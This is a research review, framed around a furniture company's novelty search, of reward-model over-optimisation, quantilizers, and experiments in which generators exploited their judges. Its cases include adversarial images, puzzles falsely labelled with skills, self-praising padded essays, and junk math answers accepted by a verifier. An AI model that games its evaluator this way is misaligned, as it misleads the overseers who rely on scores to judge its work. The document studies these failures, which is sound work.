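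In the experiment, the stand-in for people was a neural network of the same general design as the judges, so the measurements miss any errors they all shared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A formula with a d² term fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

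### How much search a judge can support

An anchor limits the damage by keeping the generator close to its starting point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the damage that a weak anchor allows. If the judge overrates a chair by e points, the optimal generator under an anchor of strength λ makes that chair exp(e/λ) times too common relative to a correctly rated chair. For an error of one point, the factor is 2.7 at λ = 1, 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and 148 at λ = 0.2.

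Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors that are independent between them, but not the errors they all share, however many judges the company adds.

Anchors may also help less than their popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that an anchor had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. The true score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whether or not an anchor had slowed it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

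How far should a company let the search go, given the ratings it has? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on the average gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all possible candidates that suit the current request. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M candidates, of which about 2pM suit the current request. We can't expect a longer search to beat the best candidate the judge has evidence about.

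More ratings raise this limit slowly. If every candidate is relevant, the gain is at most 4.2σ with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the limit by about 24%. If the company wants an unusual type of chair that makes up one in 1,000 possible designs, the gain is at most 2.0σ with 3,000 comparisons.

To test the result, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and trained much smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score reachable with each judge grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M.

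The proof assumes that each candidate's quality is independent of the others, so the judge learns nothing about a new chair from similar ones. Real judges do learn from similar chairs, which can help them. But the ideal judge in the proof also gives every unfamiliar candidate an average score, so searching too long wastes effort without making the results worse. A real judge can give an unfamiliar bad chair a very high score, and then the results get worse.

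### Two curves with similar shapes

The over-optimisation curve shows how true quality changes with the amount of optimisation. It looks like the inverted-U curve from the experiments on taste, but it comes from the judge's errors rather than from people's tastes.

Either curve can occur without the other. If people like moderate novelty best and the judge is perfect, the search goes straight to moderately novel chairs and quality never falls. If people like every increase in novelty but the judge wrongly gives high scores to badly built chairs, quality can still rise and then collapse. The batches in the table above improved and then got worse, even though that example didn't involve people's taste for novelty. So Hung and Chen's finding that moderately novel chairs looked most beautiful is not evidence of when a search should stop, and Gao and colleagues' results don't show how novel a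 chair should be.

Hard optimisation often produces strange chairs, so company staff could confuse chairs that exploit the judge's mistakes with chairs that are too novel for people. To tell which they have, they could ask people to rate equally novel chairs, some chosen by the search and some drawn at random from the generator. If people prefer the random chairs, the search is exploiting the judge. If they dislike both about equally, the chairs may be too novel for them.

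The over-optimisation curve does not always rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that best-of-n sampling can produce only four shapes, whatever the true quality of the candidates: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

This claim is too strong. Suppose people would reject the half of the chairs that the judge scores lowest, accept the next 40%, reject the next 9.9% and accept the top 0.1%. The chance that people accept the chair the judge scores highest rises from 40% with one chair to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 50, and rises again to 99% with 5,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score increases, but a company cannot assume that about its own judge.

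### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit harm without knowing where the judge is wrong (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). Her method, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution, such as the output of a generator that imitates existing chairs. It ranks this output by some score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from those at random.

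Let D(x) be the probability that the trusted generator produces chair x, and let h(x) be the harm the chair does, which is zero or more. Picking from the top fraction makes each chair in it 1/q times as likely as before and removes all the others. (A chair on the boundary may rise by less.) The new probability Q(x) is therefore never more than D(x)/q, and the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_x Q(x)h(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_x D(x)h(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[h]}{q}$$

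This bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds even if the score ranks the most harmful chairs first. If one in 1,000 trusted chairs collapses when someone sits on it, the risk is at most one in 100 when picking from the top 10%, and at most one in ten when picking from the top 1%.

Lowering the risk of collapse means accepting less novelty. Suppose the novelty of trusted chairs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the company uses novelty as the score. If it tolerates one collapse in 100, it must pick from the top 10%, where average novelty is 0.48. The most novel of a million chairs would have a novelty of about 0.79, so the company gives up almost two-thirds of the possible increase over the mean. Accepting ten times the risk, by picking from the top 1%, raises average novelty only to 0.57.

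A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. Picking from the top 10% produces a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, but another generator with the same KL divergence could produce collapsing chairs 43% of the time. A KL limit restricts only an average, so something rare can still become far more likely, whereas a quantilizer limits the increase for each chair. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes no chair more than n times as likely.

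The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the trusted distribution, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. An open-ended search could quickly lose the protection if the company retrains its generator on the chosen chairs and then treats the result as trusted. Each round of picking from the top 10% multiplies the limit on harm by 10. After three rounds, the limit is 1,000 times the original harm, which in this example allows every chair to collapse.

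*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simple control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations got better true scores than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did clearly better on the hopping robot task but somewhat worse on the other two.

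One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The trained programs only approximate the ideal quantilizer, so they can do worse than the guarantee. Carey also shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if there is a limit to how much the score can underrate an action. If there is a limit only to how much it can overrate one, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee.

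### When a cap on novelty helps

A simpler rule would reject every chair that is too far from the original designs. This can help by keeping the search where good chairs are fairly common. If a stays above 0.1 and f stays at 0.05, at least two-thirds of the chairs accepted from a random sample are good.

For this to work, the judge must be accurate in every direction inside the cap, not only on average. In the earlier example, the judge's average error rate was 5%, but it misjudged every well-lit bad chair.

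The search must also be limited. Suppose the judge gives its highest scores to a bad type of chair that makes up one in 100,000 of the generator's output. A search that picks the best of 100 random chairs has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search through a million is almost certain to find one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result about agents that pursue a fixed score based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, and limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Specifying a safe score would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The result depends on most outcomes being far worse than the starting point, which is more plausible for an agent managing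 an energy grid, one of the paper's examples, than for a program that draws chairs.

Finally, the judge's errors must not be clustered. Suppose the judge still accepts 5% of bad chairs, but its errors are scattered, so that each variation on a wrongly accepted chair has an independent 5% chance of passing. The first round again produces a batch that is 67% good. But most variations on the bad chairs fail, so the good share rises to 97% after two rounds and 99.8% after three. A company should not count on this, because neural networks tend to give similar chairs similar scores, so a judge that wrongly accepts one chair will probably accept many variations on it too.

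## Image generators pushed away from the typical

Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, pushed an image generator steadily towards less typical pictures and asked people how creative the results were. They did this both without restraints on the search and with two restraints that act as judges. This is the closest experiment to a direct test of the chair company's plan.

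### How to leave the typical behind

The generator, Kandinsky 2.1, works in two steps. One network turns a text prompt into an image embedding, and another draws a picture from it. The embeddings come from an image-text model called CLIP.

To measure what is typical, Song and Elgammal had the first network produce 5,000 embeddings for a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle". They compressed each one from 768 numbers to 50, which kept more than 95% of the variation, and fitted a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. The search then adjusts the generator to make its output as improbable as possible under that Gaussian. The quantity it minimises is

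$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{creative}} = \log \hat{G}(e) = c - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here e_i is the i-th compressed number minus its average, σ_i is its standard deviation among the 5,000 samples, and c is a constant. For an ordinary picture each term averages 1, so the sum is about 50. The sum has no upper limit, so the formula gives the search no stopping point.

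The formula measures distance in standard deviations, so a change of a given size counts for more in a feature that varies little. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, moving it 0.5 from the average adds 0.25 to the sum. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the same move adds 25. The search therefore increases the sum most by changing features that hardly vary in ordinary pictures. Almost every chair has a seat, so removing the seat may be one of the easiest ways to make a chair improbable.

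The first restraint is an anchor, the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the text prompt's. Adding it to the novelty term did not work well, because the novelty term had a much stronger effect and no fixed weight suited every subject. Song and Elgammal's program instead works only on novelty while the picture is similar enough to the prompt. If similarity drops too low, the program works only on raising it until it recovers. This works like a pass-or-fail filter, with the same pull towards the edge of what the filter accepts.

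The second restraint is a vision-language model, a language model that can also read images. Every 25 steps, the program draws a picture and asks the model whether it still shows the subject. If the answer is no, the run ends. The anchor is a formula whose numerical value can guide the search, but a "no" from the vision-language model doesn't indicate how to get a "yes". That should make the model harder to exploit, although a company that ran thousands of searches and kept the pictures that passed would still be selecting for ones the model wrongly accepts.

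### With the restraints switched off

Song and Elgammal switched off both restraints and ran the search five times on one subject, aliens, with different random numbers each time. People rated the pictures' creativity from 0 to 5. As the search went on, the scores climbed to around 3 ("interesting") and 4 ("very interesting"), then fell towards 0. Song and Elgammal conclude that this validates Berlyne's inverted-U curve.

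The rating scale makes the result weaker than it looks. The survey used the generator's default alien as an example and fixed its score at 1, for "boring". A score of 0 meant "out of domain", so the picture no longer showed an alien. A run that starts from the default picture and ends in a mess therefore has to begin at 1 and finish at 0, and any improvement along the way makes the scores rise and then fall. The raters mainly showed how good the pictures in the middle of the run were.

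A fall to 0 also doesn't show that people dislike too much novelty. In Berlyne's theory, a strange thing becomes unpleasant because it is too stimulating, but a picture that no longer shows an alien may score 0 because it failed at the task. The raters scored creativity, not liking, and the curve plots their scores against training steps, not measured novelty. There were also only five runs, all on aliens. That is an odd choice of subject because nobody can say exactly what an alien must look like, so pictures of a chair would probably go out of domain sooner.

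The decline probably occurred because the search moved the embeddings into regions where the second network had not been trained to produce images. Over-optimising a judge can't explain it either, because the search no longer used one. The practical lesson for the company is that an unrestrained search can pass through a range of good designs and keep going, and the novelty score will not show when it has left that range.

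### With one restraint missing

Song and Elgammal also removed the restraints one at a time while generating pictures of fruit. Without the anchor, the pictures drifted until they no longer showed fruit.

Without the vision-language model, the search exploited the anchor. The main subject turned into a human figure, but the similarity score stayed high because the search scattered small fruit motifs around the picture, and fruit anywhere in the image raises the CLIP score. According to Song and Elgammal, the vision-language model would have ended this run, so two judges with different weaknesses worked better here than one.

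Changing which part of the generator the search could adjust led to a different failure. When the search could alter only the adjective in a prompt such as "a creative handbag", the results were consistently creative but tended to converge on vivid colour, which is an easy way to make an image look improbable. Letting the search adjust a small set of extra weights in the first network produced more varied shapes. Letting it alter the embedding directly ruined the pictures within 200 steps, so limiting what a search can change is one way to keep it from ruining the images.

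The vivid handbags are an example of settling, caused by the novelty score. Surface effects would also be a poor use of novelty for a furniture company. In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) asked five people with design training to compare pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. Rankings of overall creativity correlated more strongly with rankings of creativity in shape (0.84) than in texture (0.58).

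Both restraints can be satisfied while the pictures remain unappealing. On another handbag run, the search first made its pictures improbable by changing the background. Song and Elgammal marked this result as bad by hand, fitted a second Gaussian to pictures like it, and added a term to push the search away:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \alpha \log \hat{G}_{\text{neg}}(e)$$

(Their paper prints a minus sign in front of α, but the search minimises the total, so a minus sign would pull the search towards the bad pictures.) The next attempt produced an ugly style, which they marked too. The third found new shapes and colour patterns that they liked.

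This is again the problem of distance without direction. A handbag against a peculiar background is still a handbag, so both restraints allowed it. The information about taste came from two researchers looking at pictures. *Breaking Visual Conventions* (2026) still describes unexpected yet meaningful images as hard to generate without explicit human guidance.

Song and Elgammal show example pictures from these tests but don't report how often each failure occurred. The examples are good evidence that drift, exploitation and settling can all happen in one system, but we can't tell from them which is most common.

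### ConceptLab and the sofa without a seat

Song and Elgammal compared their full method with an earlier one, ConceptLab. For each of eight subjects, people saw three pictures from each method and chose the more creative set. The new method received a majority of the votes for every subject, including 70.8% for aliens and 75% for vehicles.

ConceptLab, which Richardson, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptLab*, introduced, moves away from named things instead of from a fitted distribution. To invent a pet, it learns an embedding for a new word by minimising

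$$\mathcal{L} = S_{\text{neg}} + \lambda(1 - S_{\text{pos}})$$

S_pos is the picture's similarity to "pet", and S_neg is its average similarity to a list of known pets. Every 250 steps, a vision-language model names the animal in the current picture, and the program adds that name to the list. If λ is too small, the result is no longer a pet, and if it is too large, the result is an ordinary cat or dog. Richardson and colleagues chose λ = 1.

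An average over a long list changes little when the picture closely matches one item. If the list has 20 animals and the picture's similarity to a cat rises by 0.2, the average rises by only 0.01. Richardson and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the closest match.

Song and Elgammal argue that this approach suits subjects with clear subcategories and works badly for chairs and aliens, which lack them. That can't fully explain their method's lead, which was larger for vehicles, a subject with obvious subcategories. They asked only which pictures were more creative, so the comparison doesn't show which method produced more acceptable ones.

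Separate evidence suggests that ConceptLab has trouble with acceptability. Richardson and colleagues found that without a cap on the similarity score, the generator began to write the category's name in the picture, because CLIP scores a picture containing the word "pet" as similar to a pet. They fixed this by adding a cap, which removes the reward for pushing the score any higher.

The cap did not remove every error. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) report that ConceptLab produced cups with no hollow and sofas with nowhere to sit. They describe such pictures as adversarial examples. They also used CLIP and GPT-4 to score 400 pictures per method, showing pets, plants, garments and vehicles.

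| Method | CLIP similarity to the category | Share GPT-4 confirmed as the category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.282 | 100% |
| Prompt asking for something creative | 0.267 | 93.3% |
| ConceptLab | 0.270 | 86.2% |

ConceptLab ranks slightly ahead of the creative prompt under CLIP and behind it under GPT-4, as one would expect if it had partly exploited CLIP, the model it optimises against. But the CLIP difference is tiny, and the two prompt-only methods used a newer generator, which may explain some of the gap under GPT-4.

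People's ratings of ConceptLab depended on what they were asked and which methods it was compared with. In Richardson and colleagues' study, 30 people rated how well pictures matched the category while avoiding the excluded kinds. ConceptLab averaged 3.77 out of 5, against 1.90 and 1.79 for two generators that were given a list of things to avoid. Golan and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, had 25 people judge novelty and validity separately, and found that ConceptLab's moderate novelty came with a significant loss of validity.

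### Paintings that fit no style

Elgammal had worked on a similar idea nine years earlier in *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which describes Creative Adversarial Networks. These build on a standard pair of networks, a generator that produces pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real paintings. The generator improves by producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, so on its own this setup rewards imitation.

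Elgammal and colleagues trained their discriminator on about 75,000 paintings in 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The generator had to produce pictures that the discriminator took for art but could not assign to a style. With only two styles, and a probability p that the picture belongs to the first, the penalty for having a recognisable style is

$$-\log\big(p(1-p)\big)$$

The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when p is 0.5, and rises to 2.41 at p = 0.9 and 4.62 at p = 0.99. The judge here is the "art or not" classifier, which learned only what paintings look like and had no ratings of what people enjoy.

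In the first of four experiments, 18 people recruited online thought an artist had made 53% of the system's pictures, compared with 35% for an ordinary network of the same family. They also rated the system's pictures higher for liking, at 3.2 out of 5 compared with 2.8. Image quality may explain much of that difference, because the ordinary network's pictures had a quarter of the width and height. When Elgammal and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal resolution, the liking scores were 3.30 and 3.23.

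The fairest test of novelty compared the full system with a version that had learned the styles but had no penalty for matching them. Art history students found the full system's picture more novel in 59% of pairs and more appealing in 60%, so departing from known styles did not make the pictures less appealing, at least over this range. However, the version without the penalty tended to produce dreamlike portraits and landscapes, and mistakes in a face are easier to spot than mistakes in an abstract pattern.

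People also rated the system's pictures above paintings from Art Basel 2016, a leading contemporary art fair, on several scales. Elgammal and colleagues leave the interpretation open, but one possibility they raise is that the raters preferred older styles. In that case, the high scores might even be a sign that the pictures were not very creative.

### Separating what fits from what is familiar

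A single probability can't distinguish a chair nobody has thought of from a broken one, because both are rare. In *Cultural Alien Sampler*, Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by training two small models on concepts found in paintings, such as "rabbit" or "machinery". One model learned which concepts appear together in a painting, to measure coherence, and the other learned which appear anywhere in the same artist's work, to measure cultural typicality.

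The sampler generates 256 combinations from the coherence model and ranks them by both measures, with rank 1 the most coherent or most typical. It then picks the highest value of

$$S = 0.15\,(256 - R_{\text{coherence}}) - 0.85\,(256 - R_{\text{typicality}})$$

A cliché that ranks first for both coherence and typicality gets a score of -178.5. Nonsense that ranks last for both gets 0, and a combination ranked 50th for coherence and 250th for typicality gets 25.8. The score is still a weighted sum, so a coherent combination can end up below nonsense. One that ranks first for coherence but 200th for typicality gets -9.4. Drawing every candidate from the coherence model reduces this problem.

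Artiles and colleagues compared four sources of concepts: their sampler, GPT-4o, random choice and art students. For each source, the same language model turned the concepts into prompts for the same image generator. One group of 50 people compared the pictures for originality, and another 50 compared them for harmony, meaning whether the elements belonged together.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the published scores imply that the sampler's picture would beat GPT-4o's about 56% of the time on harmony and 51% on originality. Only the harmony difference was statistically significant. The sampler's advantage over GPT-4o was therefore mainly in harmony, although Artiles and colleagues had designed it to find unfamiliar combinations. The sampler did about as well as the art students on both measures.

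The difference in variety was larger. Artiles and colleagues ran each automated method for 200 rounds from five starting points. When GPT-4o could suggest any concept, 95% of its rounds were close to an earlier one, compared with 45% for the sampler. In a separate set of shorter runs, some version of "quantum physics" appeared every time, whatever the starting concepts, despite instructions to seek novelty. The sampler, however, can only recombine concepts from a fixed list of 3,500.

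The human comparisons covered only the first ten rounds, so the only evidence from the long runs is distance between embeddings. Random choice moved almost as far from its starting points as the sampler did (1.25 compared with 1.33), but in the short runs people had found its pictures the least harmonious.

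## Searches that fooled their judges

Song and Elgammal's search fooled its similarity score with scattered fruit motifs. Other searches have fooled their judges in similar ways with puzzles, essays and scientific hypotheses. In several of these cases, researchers could measure how wrong the judge was by checking the results in a way the search didn't use.

### Pictures that only a network could recognise

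In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used as their judge an image classifier, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as starfish and baseballs. They searched with MAP-Elites, using one cell per category, and each cell kept the picture the classifier put in that category with the most confidence. A small program drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

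After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in the pictures was 88%, similar to its confidence in real photographs, and many pictures scored above 99.99%. The pictures varied widely, but people could not tell what they were supposed to show. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background but did not look like a ball.

The drawing program could produce better pictures than this. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used the same kind of program to breed pictures, repeatedly choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Many of the results were recognisable, and the classifier's top label often matched the name a visitor had given the picture. So the same method produced recognisable pictures when people chose the parents, but meaningless ones when the classifier did. The comparison is loose because visitors could follow up whatever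 they found, while the classifier-guided search had to produce pictures for 1,000 named categories.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one category from another. If red stitching separates baseballs from everything else in the training photographs, the classifier can label a picture a baseball because it has the stitching, even if it shows no ball. Many of the pictures that fooled the classifier repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered its confidence slightly. A judge that has learned to tell popular chairs from unpopular ones could have the same weakness. If curved armrests are common on popular chairs, the search might produce a chair with far more of them than anyone could use.

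Nguyen and colleagues tried two remedies. Showing the pictures to a second network caught some of them, but both networks gave others at least 99.99% confidence. They also retrained networks that recognise handwritten digits, adding a category for pictures that had fooled them. The retrained networks put the old pictures in the new category, but new searches still found pictures that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

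### Puzzles with false labels

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a quality-diversity search for Python programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short test program, solved by writing a second program whose output passes the test. ACES measures difficulty by having a language model attempt each puzzle 50 times. It discards puzzles the model never solves and favours those the model rarely solves.

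A labelling model decides which of 20 skills, such as recursion, a puzzle requires. Each of the 21,700 combinations of skills has its own cell. To fill the cells, ACES picks a target combination at random, takes example puzzles from the three nearest occupied cells, and prompts a generator, also a language model, to write new puzzles that need the target skills.

In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed the target skills, whether or not the code needed them. The labelling model accepted the descriptions and put the puzzles in the wrong cells. Most of the cells filled, so the archive seemed to contain many different sophisticated puzzles. Dharna and colleagues add that this happened in a run that started from only three puzzles.

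The false labels then spread because ACES used the mislabelled puzzles as examples for new ones. Suppose one cell contains 200 correctly labelled puzzles and another contains a single mislabelled one. If ACES draws on both cells equally often, the mislabelled puzzle serves as an example 200 times as often as the average puzzle in the first cell. The generator may only have repeated the target skills named in its prompt, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as lying.

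The problem is easy to see by comparing a puzzle's code with its description, but counting filled cells doesn't reveal it. Pourcel and colleagues report that they reduced the problem by having a model describe the finished code without being told the target skills, then having the labelling model work from that description. They also measured variety using embeddings that the search never used.

The difficulty score is harder to fool because it depends on running code. Pourcel and colleagues thought of one way to fool it, though they never saw it happen: a puzzle could ignore the answer and accept at random one time in 50. It would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50 attempts, and if it accepted only one or two, it would look extremely hard.

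Rainbow Teaming, a similar search for testing the safety of language models, also misled the classifier that scored its results. Dharna and colleagues report that a judge that made comparisons was harder to mislead.

### Padding and self-praise

Comparisons also helped in an experiment on writing. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write, mainly in Chinese. In one version, an ordinary reward model trained on about 200,000 pairs of answers served as the judge. The language model learned to write long answers and add passages explaining how well they met the request. Some of its answers became unreadable.

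In the other version, the judge compared two answers, wrote a critique and gave each a score. The program randomly picked one of the model's answers to a prompt and rewarded the other answers that beat it. The model trained with the ordinary judge wrote answers that were 45% longer on average, with seven times as much self-justification.

Jia and colleagues noticed the problem partly because two automatic tests disagreed:

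| Model | Public benchmark | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with the ordinary judge | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with the comparing judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The in-house test used a separate reward model whose scores agreed well with human judgments. On the public benchmark, the model with the padded and sometimes unreadable answers scored higher than every other model compared. A company that checked its search with a second automatic judge could therefore miss such problems, because both judges could make the same mistakes.

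The comparing judge was harder to exploit even though it was less accurate on finished text. On two sets of writing, its choices matched people's preferences 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, versus 64.7% and 62.8% for the ordinary judge. Jia and colleagues changed the training method along with the judge, so the experiment doesn't show which change reduced the exploitation.

The ordinary judge did much less damage when training began from a model that had already learned from examples of good answers. The in-house score then rose from 3.31 to 3.69, compared with 3.93 for the comparing judge. People checked only these models, on 166 prompts. They preferred the comparing judge's model to its starting point 47 times and the reverse 13 times, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. Against the ordinary judge's model, the count was 28 to 18, a difference that could easily be chance. (The remaining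 comparisons were ties.)

### Novel because they were false

A false hypothesis can be harder to spot than a padded essay because it may look as good as a true one. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, got around this by using hypotheses that a computer can check against two public tables. One table lists the accuracy of every network in a family of small designs, and the other lists the results of many training settings. A typical hypothesis is that replacing one component of a network helps more when another component is absent. For the first table, Yang and Shi counted such a hypothesis as true if it held by at least two percentage points on each of three sets of images.

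A language model wrote ten hypotheses at a time, either from a plain request or by following a longer procedure. Another language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the procedure to raise the ratings from a judge, Anthropic's model Opus. The judge rated each set of hypotheses for novelty and for quality, each from 1 to 10, and the optimiser used the sum of the two ratings.

Yang and Shi tuned the procedure with one generator on the network table, then applied it unchanged to two more generators and to the second table. The table below compares the procedure with the plain request. Precision is the share of hypotheses that were true, and the last three columns show changes in the ratings. The Opus changes come from a second round of judging. GPT (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) served as a second judge.

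| Table and generator | Precision, plain request | Precision, tuned procedure | Opus, sum | GPT, novelty | GPT, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, Sonnet | 79% | 43% | +0.67 | +0.83 | -0.79 |
| Networks, Opus | 87% | 28% | +0.62 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| Networks, GPT | 69% | 26% | +0.67 | +1.08 | -0.75 |
| Settings, Sonnet | 82% | 43% | +1.42 | +0.88 | -0.58 |
| Settings, Opus | 90% | 42% | +1.92 | +0.88 | -0.54 |
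| Settings, GPT | 89% | 35% | +0.46 | +0.88 | -0.54 |

The procedure raised Opus's ratings in every row while cutting precision by 46% to 68%. GPT's quality ratings fell every time, but its novelty ratings rose by at least as much, so the drop in quality didn't show in their sum.

Precision fell partly because the optimiser wrote a rule against the two types of hypothesis that are most often true, on the grounds that experts find them obvious. In the network table, claims about how a component's current value affects the benefit of changing it are true 27.5% of the time, claims that involve removing a connection 17.3%, and all others 6.7%. When Sonnet used the tuned procedure, the first type fell from 68% of its hypotheses to 3%, and claims of neither type rose from 3% to 74%. If Sonnet had drawn claims at random in these proportions, the share of true ones would have fallen from about 24%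 to 10%.

The ban explains only part of the drop. For the training settings, 80% to 96% of the "other" claims were true with the plain request, but only 35% to 43% were true with the tuned procedure, so the procedure also led the generators to pick worse claims of the same type.

The judges may have been right that the hypotheses were novel. If experts understand a field well, many of the claims that would surprise them are false. Similarly, the search for new chairs may find designs that nobody has built because they would fall over.

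Yang and Shi warn that they tested only one judge-tuned procedure, from one run of the optimiser. That procedure lowered precision for several generators, but this does not show that tuning for a judge always does so. An optimiser rewarded instead for true but unexpected claims found a two-stage selection step that did not lower precision.

### Which blind spot a search finds first

Before a search starts, a company could test its judge on many kinds of bad chair and find that it accepts several. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which of a judge's weaknesses training would exploit first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept junk answers that contain no mathematics. The researchers studied 14 patterns of junk answer and seven judges.

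Their prediction used a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

N is the number of answers in each training step (256 here), p is the share of the model's answers that follow the pattern before training, and f is the judge's false-acceptance rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training. If the model never produces a pattern, that pattern earns no rewards, however high its false-acceptance rate.

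The table shows two patterns from one run.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's answers before training | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| False-acceptance rate | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Training step at which it took off | 40 | 50 |

The judge was more likely to accept B, but the model produced A almost four times as often, so A took off first.

In the main experiment, 12 of 36 training runs ended in exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure took off first in all 12. The pattern with the highest false-acceptance rate took off first in only six, and the model's most frequent junk pattern in only two.

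The judge's overall accuracy did not predict how often training would exploit it in these runs. Training exploited one judge, which was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

Lyu and colleagues could tell when the judge was wrong because a separate program checked the answers without affecting the reward. In four more runs, they tested a simple repair, a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that had won before, and another began to spread rapidly only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the remaining two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-acceptance rate, and the original winner won again.

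All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method generates eight answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer gets a boost of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The boost is 1.87 at q = 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.70 at q = 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. When the model rarely solves a problem, an accepted junk answer is often the only rewarded answer in its group. A search for very novel chairs may resemble the hard problems, since good ones are probably rare.

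Lyu and colleagues had to make junk answers more common to get these results. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model followed any of the 14 patterns, so they added junk to the examples used to prepare it for training. Junk made up about a quarter of these examples in the main experiment and only 3% to 3.8% in six further runs, where exposure again predicted the first winner every time. Three runs without added junk showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments used one small model and patterns that researchers already knew about, so they show which weakness wins when several are available, but not how often a larger model would find one by itself.

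### From one blind spot to a worse one

In some runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, as B did in the example above. At the start, the judge accepted about 22% of all answers. Pattern A's acceptance rate of 69% was far above this average, so training made A more common. As A filled the output, the average rose towards 69%, and training did little more to favour A. B's acceptance rate was still 17 points higher, so B kept growing and had replaced A by the end of the run.

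In all six runs that had a later takeover of this kind, the new pattern had a higher false-acceptance rate than the one before it. This is direct evidence of drift towards blind spots. The search began with a weakness that was easy to reach, then moved to one that the judge accepted more reliably.

Pattern B could take over from pattern A only if the model still produced B. In one run, B disappeared from the output even though the judge accepted it more often, and A kept its place. These experiments had no novelty score. Such a score would have penalised the model for repeating A, but it might also have kept the model producing rare patterns such as B until one of them took over.

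### When the gains were real

Training on a judge of creative writing doesn't always go wrong. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one case where an extra check made the difference. When a language model was trained on a writing judge alone, the judge's scores rose higher than with any other method tested, but the answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's success rate also fell from 83.4% to 80.4% on a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as word limits.

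They then added a second model to check whether each answer obeyed the explicit instructions in the prompt. If any answers to a prompt break the rules, the program subtracts a penalty from their rewards that is large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

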